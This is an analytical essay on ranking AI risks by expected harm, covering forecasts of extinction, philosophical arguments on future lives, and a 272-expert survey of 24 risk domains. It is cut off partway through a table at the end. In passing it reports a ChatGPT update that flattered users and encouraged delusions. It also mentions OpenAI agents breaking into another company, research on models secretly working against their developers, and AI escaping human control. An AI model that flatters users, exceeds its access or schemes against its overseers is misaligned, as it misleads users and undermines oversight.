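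On these guesses, chatbots would rank above biological attacks if AI adds 200 deaths a year from such attacks, as the 2025 laboratory trial's central estimate implies. They would rank far below biological attacks if AI adds 12,000, as in Righetti's second scenario. Chatbots would have to raise their users' suicide rate by 16 per cent to cause that many deaths.

### The charge of crowding out

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the crowding-out argument in March 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. They wrote that the letter's speculative dangers distracted from existing harms and made those harms harder to address. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they supported the argument with a forecast that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. If so,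 they argue, bias, inequality, concentrated power and the decline of public trust matter more than sudden catastrophe.

They also object to some of the measures meant to prevent catastrophe. Keeping powerful models in the hands of a few companies might stop a terrorist, but it would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to build defences. Work on the extreme risk would then make a likelier one worse, as well as taking resources from work on it. But their conclusion depends on their forecast of slow change, so someone who expects AI to change the world within a few years could accept their logic and reach the opposite ranking.

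Companies can answer that different teams handle different harms. OpenAI says in the framework that its wider safety work covers many risks below the severe threshold, and there is evidence for this. In October 2025 the company said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, which already covered self-harm. So a company may still test for a risk after removing it from the framework.

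But the work outside the framework is less binding. OpenAI has committed to having sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High level in a tracked category, and a group of senior staff reviews those safeguards. It has published no equivalent level for emotional reliance or persuasion. The company also announced the additional mental health tests only after families began to sue.

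The other defence is that a society can learn from frequent harms and correct them, but may get no second chance after a pandemic. OpenAI argues similarly in a footnote that experience with released products is useful for existing risks, but that new ones may need safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". This is a good reason to spend more on testing for a rare disaster than its expected harm alone would justify.

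A ChatGPT update in April 2025 shows both the strength and the weakness of that defence. OpenAI released it ten days after dropping persuasion from the framework, and it made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users complained that the model endorsed bad decisions and encouraged delusions, and the company began to withdraw the update within four days. It could not have reversed an epidemic so quickly. But OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release, and that it had gone ahead although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users discovered the fault after release, and withdrawing the update did not help those who had already acted on the model's advice.

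### Evidence on attention and on testing

The best evidence on crowding out concerns public attention. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported the three experiments on American and British opinion described earlier. The 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then rated how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results.

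This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes the public forget about discrimination or lost jobs. We can't infer much about testing from it, because people can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but an engineer who spends five months building a cyber test can't spend those months on a test for manipulation. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines soon after people read them, while critics are concerned about how years of coverage influence legislators, funders and companies.

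The reactor designers who studied the giant pipe break and neglected small leaks are a clearer example of crowding out among specialists. They were choosing which accidents to study at the same plant with the same staff, so studying one left less time for the other.

For AI, the nearest measure of crowding out is a count of publications. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, while attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined. The study also found large gaps in research on misinformation and on persuasive or addictive features. Crowding out would produce this pattern, but companies may have other reasons to publish less about harms from their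 own products, including the risk of lawsuits.

No leading AI company appears to publish its testing budget by risk domain, and the scattered figures available mostly concern extreme risks. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the training runs it covers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for the three tracked categories: cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and self-improvement. The outside evaluators who began work at OpenAI in November 2026 will first examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers.

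None of this shows that work on manipulation or self-harm would have received the money otherwise. Fear of a catastrophe can increase a safety budget as well as divert money from other risks. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its own agents broke into another company, and without the break-in it might have spent the same sum on training larger models.

Companies could settle much of the dispute by publishing the staff time they spend on each domain. OpenAI's figures for the year before and the year after April 2025 would show whether work on persuasion shrank or moved to another team when persuasion left the framework. Companies could also add a yearly threshold to the one for single events, so that they test before release for any harm likely to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a year, whether through one event or many.

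## Human extinction: how much extra weight it should get

Extinction comes first in any worst-case ranking, but its place in a ranking by expected harm depends on how likely it is. Some philosophers and economists argue that extinction deserves more weight than the deaths alone would give it. Whether they are right affects the ranking less than the probability does. At the probabilities forecasters usually give, extinction ranks first by expected harm even without the extra weight.

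### Counting only deaths

The best-known probability comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for several months. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Both groups counted a world with fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. Spread evenly over 78 years and 8.2 billion people, the two figures give these expected deaths per year:

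- AI experts: 0.03 × 8.2 billion ÷ 78 = 3.2 million
- Superforecasters: 0.0038 × 8.2 billion ÷ 78 = 400,000

Righetti's estimate for AI that passes his two biological tests was 12,000 additional deaths a year. Extinction would cause the same number of expected deaths if its yearly probability were 12,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 1.5 in a million, which adds up to 0.011 per cent by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate of the probability by 2100 is 33 times as high, and the experts' is 260 times as high. So anyone who puts extinction first has to defend the probability, but doesn't need a theory about the value of future generations.

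The even spread hides when the forecasters expected the danger. They also gave figures for 2030 and 2050, which imply these expected deaths per year:

| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 1,000 | 205,000 |
| 2030 to 2050 | 120,000 | 4.4 million |
| 2050 to 2100 | 570,000 | 3.1 million |

A team that trusts the superforecasters and cares only about harm before 2030 would therefore rank biological attacks ahead of extinction. It would reverse the order if it thought tests today could prevent a disaster decades later.

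### How far to trust the probability

The newest forecasts cover catastrophes rather than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's estimates of the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow, and at 10 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at most tasks by 2030. Even at the minimum death toll of 820 million, those figures would mean about 220,000 and 1.1 million expected deaths a year.

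The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from 2022 whose answers are now known. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. This matters for extinction because superforecasters who assumed human-level AI by 2070 raised their median estimate of the risk from 0.225 to 1 per cent. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. The results give reason to expect faster AI progress than the superforecasters did, but they don't show which group is right about extinction.

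Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that debate didn't change either side's views much, although participants could earn money by being persuasive. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when events could soon have proved them wrong.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about extinction, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, according to the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Participants there also discuss a more troubling result from a separate survey of the public. When the institute asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages, people's estimates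 of extinction risk fell by a factor of a million. The same fall would reduce the experts' figure of 3.2 million deaths a year to about three. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected because they know more about the subject or about probability. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still mean that extinction no longer ranks first.

Surveys of AI researchers give higher numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey reports a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or a similar outcome, and 10 per cent under one wording of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed the question. The larger problem for a ranking by deaths is that the survey counted permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, as a similar outcome.

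In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That implies at least 82 million expected deaths a year, more than the current annual total from all causes. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from current models low. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" but said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

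Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects that nobody can prove such claims right or wrong. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, the computer scientist Eric Xing says a lethal virus is hard to make in practice. This is a stronger reason to doubt extinction than catastrophe, because extinction requires killing people in the most remote places too.

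These estimates are opinions, and they differ so widely that extinction ranks first under some but not others. The lowest estimate in Hadshar's comparison, 0.0005 per cent by 2120, gives about 420 expected deaths a year. A team can reasonably rank extinction first, but it should say whose probability it uses.

### Ninety-nine per cent and everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years and the survivors could rebuild. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the second 82 million more, so counting deaths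 alone makes the second war about 1 per cent worse.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), through experiments with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. In one comparison, a catastrophe killed either 80 per cent of humanity or everyone. Only about a quarter of participants thought extinction was uniquely bad, meaning that going from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than going from no deaths to 80 per cent. That share rose to nearly half when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, and to about half when the researchers told participants to think about long-term consequences. It reached about three-quarters when survival would lead to an extremely good future.

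Most people's first reaction is close to counting deaths, and the extra weight they give extinction depends on what they imagine would follow. The experiments can't show which answer is correct. The people who gave extinction extra weight only after a prompt may have noticed something they had overlooked or followed the researchers' hint.

### How many future lives?

Nick Bostrom put numbers on Parfit's argument in 2013. If Earth had a population of a billion for another billion years, and each person lived for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8) would then save an expected 100 million lives.

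The philosopher David Thorstad finds several faults in this kind of calculation. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he points out that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row. Even a 10^−8 chance of doing so requires an extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who make Bostrom's argument put the present risk at 15 to 20 per cent per century. A reduction in risk that looks tiny therefore requires cutting the danger in each century by a factor of about 100,000, and people today have little control over distant centuries.

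Other dangers also shorten the future that any one safeguard protects. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the expected number of further centuries is:

(1 − r) ÷ r

This is four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 99 centuries if it is 1 per cent. Thorstad applies this to a proposed $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent. The most favourable version of the original analysis put the cost at between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. If the risk from all causes is 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is $250 to $1,000, whereas the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Oddly, the more dangerous someone thinks the future is, the less they should expect humanity to gain by surviving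 one danger.

Thorstad's remaining objection is about population size. Birth rates are falling, and he cites a projection of no more than 20 to 30 billion further births in total. The table shows how much each assumption adds to the weight of extinction.

| Assumption | Future lives lost | Weight compared with deaths alone | Yearly probability that equals 12,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future people don't count | 0 | 1 | 1 in 680,000 |
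| Birth rates stay low | 30 billion | 5 | 1 in 3 million |
| 10 billion people per century, 20% risk per century | 40 billion | 6 | 1 in 4 million |
| 10 billion people per century, 1% risk per century | 1 trillion | 120 | 1 in 84 million |
| Bostrom's billion years | 10^16 | 1.2 million | 1 in 830 billion |

Thorstad's corrections remove most of the extra weight, but they depend on the danger continuing. Some of his opponents believe that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall permanently to a very low level. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that they are right and Bostrom's future follows, the expected number of future lives is 10^14, about 12,000 times the present population. This possibility is the strongest reply to Thorstad, and he mostly sets it aside.

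### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

That reply depends almost entirely on a small chance of a vast future, which leads to a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. In Bostrom's later version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fortune the next day. Suppose the wallet holds $100 and Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the man is honest. If Pascal goes by expected value, he should hand over the wallet for any promise above $100 trillion, and the mugger can make up for greater doubt by promising more.

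Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it favours even the tiniest chance of a prize over a guaranteed benefit, as long as the prize is large enough. One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore risks below a cut-off, as planners do with a reasonable worst case. But whether a risk falls below the cut-off can depend on the period over which it is averaged. A cut-off of one in 100,000 a year would exclude the superforecasters' estimate for 2030, which averages about one in 8 million a year, but not their estimate for 2100, which averages about one in 20,000 a year.

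The charge of fanaticism applies to someone who relies on the last row of the table, but not to someone who believes there is a 3 per cent chance of extinction, which is far higher than the chance of many events people insure against. A single test may change that chance very little, but lowering it by even one in a billion would save about 8.2 of the people alive today in expectation. At $10 million a life, that is worth $82 million, about forty times the cost of the laboratory trial with novices.

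Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, reached an even more extreme result in a 2009 paper on climate change. His "dismal theorem" rests on three assumptions:

- Losses have a heavy tail, because limited data leave people unsure how bad things could get.
- An extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people's consumption approaches zero.
- Nothing stops consumption from falling that far.

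Under these assumptions, the expected value of a dollar saved for the future is infinite. Suppose a dollar becomes a hundred times as valuable each time consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level. If each further fall is a tenth as likely as the one before, it adds ten times as much to the expected value, which therefore grows without limit. The expected value is finite if each further fall is a thousandth as likely, because each then adds only a tenth as much as the one before.

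William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that the theorem holds only in special conditions. Its assumptions also imply that people would give up almost everything to avoid a tiny risk of extinction, such as one from an asteroid, but people don't behave that way. He added that society can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens. With AI, that depends on whether smaller disasters come first, and the 2026 panel disagreed about whether they will.

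An infinite total doesn't help rank risks anyway. If biological attacks and loss of control could both end civilisation, both would have infinite expected harm, even if one were a million times more likely. Weitzman accepted that limiting the possible loss removes the infinity, but argued that the answer then depends heavily on the limit. The table above supports him, since the weight of extinction varies by a factor of a million depending on how many lives are at stake.

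### What people alive today should pay

Some philosophers think that it is good to make existing people happy but neither good nor bad to create more happy people. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but those who are never born as a result lose nothing. A strict version counts only people alive now, most of whom will have died by 2100. If we count only the risk up to 2050, the superforecasters' figures still give about 88,000 expected deaths a year.

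Extinction can therefore come first even for people who give future generations no weight. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the same selfish position and asks what people should pay to survive. As a comparison, he notes that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. His main inputs are:

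| Input | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Chance of extinction in ten years' time without any spending | 1% |
| Share of that risk that spending could remove | half |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | half |
| Value of a life | $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption |
| Weight on future generations | none |

If people spend G years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk in per cent is:

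0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^G

In Jones's model, people weigh this reduction against the consumption they give up. The best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. If people also care about a future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 per cent of GDP. Across 10 million simulations with varying inputs, the best level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, though it was zero in a third of them.

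The baseline result, from a draft of March 2025, is inconsistent with its own inputs. At Jones's figure of $85,000 for yearly GDP per person, spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch probably arises because the model measures spending against ten years of income but the value of life against one. If both are measured against one year's income, the first 1 per cent of a year's GDP costs $850 per person and reduces risk by an amount worth about $350, so the baseline inputs would justify no spending.

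Jones's simpler argument still holds. At $10 million a life, people should be willing to pay $100,000 each to remove a 1 per cent risk of death. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for a decade costs $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. On the AI experts' forecast, the average risk per decade is about 0.38 per cent, and removing all of it would be worth 4.5 per cent of GDP a year. On the superforecasters' forecast, it would be worth 0.6 per cent. Every version of the argument relies on a guess about how much risk the money would remove, but tests that cost a few million dollars need to remove far less risk to be worthwhile than a programme on this scale.

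### Loss of control against misuse

The extinction forecasts cover everything AI might do, not just loss of control. In an article on Jones's work, Gilson (2026) says that someone could use AI to make a virus that kills everyone, or the AI could wipe people out itself. The tournament's forecasters considered both routes and listed biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible means.

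In a separate survey after the tournament, superforecasters also estimated the risk from engineered pathogens. They gave a 0.8 per cent chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction. For AI, the figures were 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. By these estimates, roughly one AI catastrophe in six would leave almost nobody alive, compared with one in 80 for engineered pathogens, so giving extinction more weight widens the gap between the two risks.

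The table assumes that a catastrophe short of extinction kills 820 million people. For cyberattacks, it uses the earlier assumption that AI adds $50 billion a year to losses, which is equivalent to 5,000 deaths.

| Weight on extinction | AI, all routes | Engineered pathogens | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths alone | 580,000 a year | 94,000 a year | 5,000 a year |
| With 30 billion future lives | 2 million a year | 130,000 a year | 5,000 a year |
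| With 10^16 future lives | 38 times the figure for pathogens | — | negligible |

If we count deaths alone, loss of control ranks above engineered pathogens as long as it accounts for at least 16 per cent of the total for AI. If we also count the loss of the future Bostrom describes, 3 per cent is enough. The extra weight changes the order only if the share lies between those two figures, and Hadshar does not break down the total, so we cannot tell whether it does. The comparison is also rough because an attack with an AI-designed virus could be counted under both AI and engineered pathogens.

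Cyberattacks rank last in every row because financial losses, however large, are not extinction. But an AI system that escaped human control would probably need to break into computers, so a test of hacking ability also gives evidence about the risk of losing control. A team that counts only the ordinary cybercrime the test helps prevent will undervalue it.

The forecasters also distinguished between how large a risk is and where to put the next dollar. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. When dividing a hypothetical $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, they ended up giving nuclear weapons the most. But they gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. Hadshar suggests they thought work on AI was underfunded compared with work on the other risks.

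## How 272 experts ranked 24 AI risks

Most extinction forecasts treat AI as a single danger, so they are little help in choosing what to test for. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons, and published the results in June 2026. The risks rank differently by average severity, by chance of catastrophe and by the experts' stated concerns, and none of these measures is expected harm.

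### Three rounds and 100 points

The team used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

For each domain, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Putting 20 points on catastrophic meant a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. The levels cover ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

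The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

Experts gave estimates only for domains they said they knew about. For dangerous capabilities, 120 people gave estimates, but only 34 did for environmental harm, so comparing two domains partly means comparing two groups of people. On a separate question, everyone could choose the three domains that concerned them most from all 24.

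### How the order changes

The table shows the five domains with the highest average severity and three others. Dangerous capabilities covers harm from abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. Competitive dynamics means companies or states racing to build AI and releasing unsafe systems as a result. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with people's goals.

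| Domain | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% |
| Environmental harm | 3.44 or less | 17% | 12% |
| Misalignment | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |
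| Inequality and unemployment | 3.44 or less | — | 11% |

Two of these figures, 17 per cent for environmental harm and 7 per cent for false information, come from PPC Land, a trade publication. These figures are less certain than the rest because PPC Land misreports which domain concerned the experts most.

Four domains move a long way between measures:

- Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, is eighth among the experts' stated concerns but twentieth by average severity.
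- Environmental harm is outside the top five by average severity but ties for first place by the chance of catastrophe with mitigations.
- Competitive dynamics ties for first place by average severity but is seventh at best by the chance of catastrophe with mitigations.
- False information is fifth by average severity but eighth at best by the chance of catastrophe under business as usual, because governance failure, at 14 per cent, is also ahead of it.

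Saeri and colleagues suggest that stated concerns differ from severity because experts may have been swayed by prominent risks outside their own field, or because they may care about harms that the severity scale misses. The second explanation would fit overreliance, since harm from chatbots mostly builds up one person at a time. The experts did not agree closely on their concerns either. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 per cent of experts put them among their three choices. Random choices would have given each domain 12.5 per cent.

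Mitigations change the ranking because experts expected them to work better against some risks than others. The experts estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than half for competitive dynamics and by almost half for misalignment, but by less than a third for environmental harm. As a result, environmental harm ranks above misalignment with mitigations, though the two are about level without them.

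First and fifth place differ by only 0.05 in average severity, a gap that would close if each expert moved 5 of their 100 points up one level. The chance of catastrophe separates the domains better, though the 95 per cent intervals for dangerous capabilities (17 to 26 per cent) and false information (9 to 18 per cent) overlap slightly.

The experts gave all 24 domains at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, so ranking them by worst-case severity, meaning the worst plausible outcome, would leave them tied. *Severity Rankings*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public page for the data, sorts domains by the chance of catastrophe by default. This is the compromise of setting a minimum severity and then ranking by likelihood.

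### Replacing scale points with deaths

Average severity differs from expected harm because each step on the scale counts as one point, no matter how many more deaths it stands for, as in the earlier example of a 1 to 5 scale.

"Competitive dynamics" and "weapons and cyberattacks" tie at 3.49, so comparing them is a good test of how much this matters. Suppose that negligible and minor outcomes kill nobody, a substantial outcome kills 10 people, a severe one 10,000 and a catastrophic one 10 million. Each of these assumed figures lies within the study's range for its level.

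The calculation doesn't require knowing exactly how the experts spread their points over the lower levels. The average and the chance of catastrophe together limit how likely a severe outcome can be. Its probability is highest if all the remaining points are on negligible:

largest chance of a severe outcome = (average severity − 1 − 4 × chance of catastrophe) ÷ 3

- Competitive dynamics: (3.49 − 1 − 4 × 0.166) ÷ 3 = 0.61
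- Weapons and cyberattacks: (3.49 − 1 − 4 × 0.21) ÷ 3 = 0.55

| | Competitive dynamics | Weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Expected deaths from catastrophic outcomes | 1,660,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Most that severe outcomes could add | 6,100 | 5,500 |
| Most that substantial outcomes could add | under 10 | under 10 |

The catastrophic level accounts for more than 99 per cent of expected deaths in both domains, so it determines their order. Weapons and cyberattacks now lead in expected deaths by about a quarter. The catastrophic level contributes much less to their average severity, only 1.05 of 3.49 points.

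Ranking by expected deaths, with the same values, changes the order of some domains. False information ranks above environmental harm by average severity, but it has about 1.3 million expected deaths, compared with at least 1.7 million for environmental harm.

These totals are not forecasts, because the catastrophic level has no upper limit and the experts did not say how large a catastrophe they had in mind. If a typical catastrophe from competitive dynamics killed 13 million people instead of 10 million, competitive dynamics would rank above weapons and cyberattacks. A reader who wants to rank by expected harm most needs the size of a typical catastrophe, which is missing here, as it is for the top band of the British risk register.

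### A million deaths or $100 billion

An outcome can count as catastrophic because of the deaths it causes, but a financial loss of more than $100 billion also qualifies. The table converts the lowest death toll at each level into money, at $10 million a life, and compares it with the lowest financial loss for that level.

| Level | Lowest death toll | Value at $10 million a life | Lowest financial loss | Ratio |
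|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | $10 million | $1 million | 10 |
| Severe | 100 | $1 billion | $100 million | 10 |
| Catastrophic | 1 million | $10 trillion | $100 billion | 100 |

A loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe and is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, but an attack that killed 10,000 people would count only as severe. The 21 per cent chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks could therefore mean 210,000 expected deaths or an expected financial loss equivalent to 2,100 deaths, even if the catastrophe only just met the threshold.

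Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions may not be equally severe across kinds of harm. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which also counts as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial of the survey because some risks already cost more than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion does not fit any level.

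Experts could also disagree about whether to add losses together. They estimated how likely each level of harm was over five years, and the question did not limit harm to a single event. One expert, quoted by PPC Land, pointed out that harm from unemployment had already reached the substantial level if only 200 graphic designers had each lost a year's pay of $50,000, a total of $10 million. By the same reasoning, the harm would be catastrophic if two million such workers lost a total of $100 billion.

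Cybercrime could pass that threshold too. If AI adds $50 billion a year to losses, as assumed earlier, the total over five years is $250 billion. An expert who added up losses this way might consider a catastrophe almost certain, while one who pictured a single enormous attack might consider it unlikely. This ambiguity may partly explain why inequality and environmental harm score so highly, since both build up gradually.

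Another disagreement was about what to compare AI with. One expert asked whether to measure harm from biased systems in absolute terms or against what would happen without AI. In a comment on Slattery's (2026) post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo similarly wondered how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. He suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might have become associated with the risks without increasing them.

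### How to read the 10 per cent

The study's best-known result is that the panel gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as averages of the panel's beliefs, not real-world frequencies. They warn that a small change in the definitions could move a domain above or below 10 per cent, and that experts may have pictured different harms, or different routes to the same harm.

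Readers also can't combine the figures into one overall probability because the domains overlap and may affect each other, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The error could be large. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9^18), but 10 per cent if all 18 referred to the same catastrophe.

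The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established rules for managing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. For disasters that kill a million people, this argument would hold even if the figures were ten times too high. The chance would still be about one in 500 a year, and nuclear regulators have proposed a limit of one in a million per reactor-year for a large release of radioactive material. The argument is much weaker for a loss of $100 billion spread across the world over five years, because ordinary cybercrime already costs at least that much a year on the estimates given earlier.

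### Specialists and forecasters

The researchers invited 826 people by email or through referrals, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. Others joined through a public form or professional networks. To qualify, they needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Of those who gave a region, 79 per cent were from Europe or North America.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that experts may be especially worried about the subjects they work on. If specialists in one domain exaggerate more than specialists in another, the ranking will be wrong as well as the overall level of concern. This problem affects the question about top concerns less because everyone chose from the full list, but that question does not separate probability from damage.

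Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures. Saeri and colleagues give the tournament range as 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, compared with the panel's 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities. But the tournament forecasts were for events that kill roughly 800 million people, so the two sets of figures may be more consistent than they look. If deaths followed a power law with a tail exponent of 0.62, the estimate for past epidemics, an event that kills at least 800 million people would be 63 times less likely than one that kills at least a million. The panel's 21.5 per cent would then become 0.34 per cent, or 0.01 per cent with an exponent of 1.15. This calculation assumes that every catastrophe the panel had in mind would kill at least a million people, which is doubtful given the financial threshold.

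Forecasts about biological attacks cover outcomes closer in severity to those the panel considered, and they suggest that its figures are high. In the survey described earlier, the median expert gave a 1.5 per cent chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 if AI matched top virologists. At that rate, the chance over five years would be about 7 per cent. The panel gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 per cent chance of an outcome at least ten times as deadly or equally catastrophic in some other way. Cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and financial losses could explain some of the difference, but the study gives no separate figures for them.

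Saeri and colleagues consider their results consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That may be close enough to justify concern, but it is too imprecise to rank the risks. Under business as usual, the highest chance of catastrophe is 21.5 per cent and the lowest is probably above 5 per cent, so the highest is probably no more than about four times the lowest. An error that affected every domain equally would leave the order unchanged, but a tenfold error in one domain could move that domain from the top of the list to the bottom.

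### From 24 domains to a list of tests

The categories fit poorly with the choices evaluators face. Biological attacks and cyberattacks share a category, so the ranking can't show which to test first. Help with making a biological weapon could also fall under another category, dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics is more a cause of harm than a type of harm, since the damage from a rushed, unsafe model comes through something else, such as a cyberattack. Evaluators can also learn little about governance failure or the concentration of power from testing a model, though both matter to governments.

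The severity scale also leaves out any harm to AI systems themselves, if they are capable of suffering. Experts therefore struggled to rate AI welfare, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

The study did not ask which particular measures would work or what they would cost. A smaller exercise came closer to asking how useful a new test would be. Its authors wanted to decide which safety benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, researchers should build next. They started with a table from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, which gives each risk a median scenario with a rough probability and a severity score. They then scored how well existing benchmarks covered the risk, from 0 to 10, and calculated:

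need for a new benchmark = probability × severity × (10 − coverage)

Five of their results show how much the last term matters:

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Expected severity | Coverage | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News feeds that reinforce people's views | 75% | 30 | 22.5 | 0 | 225 |
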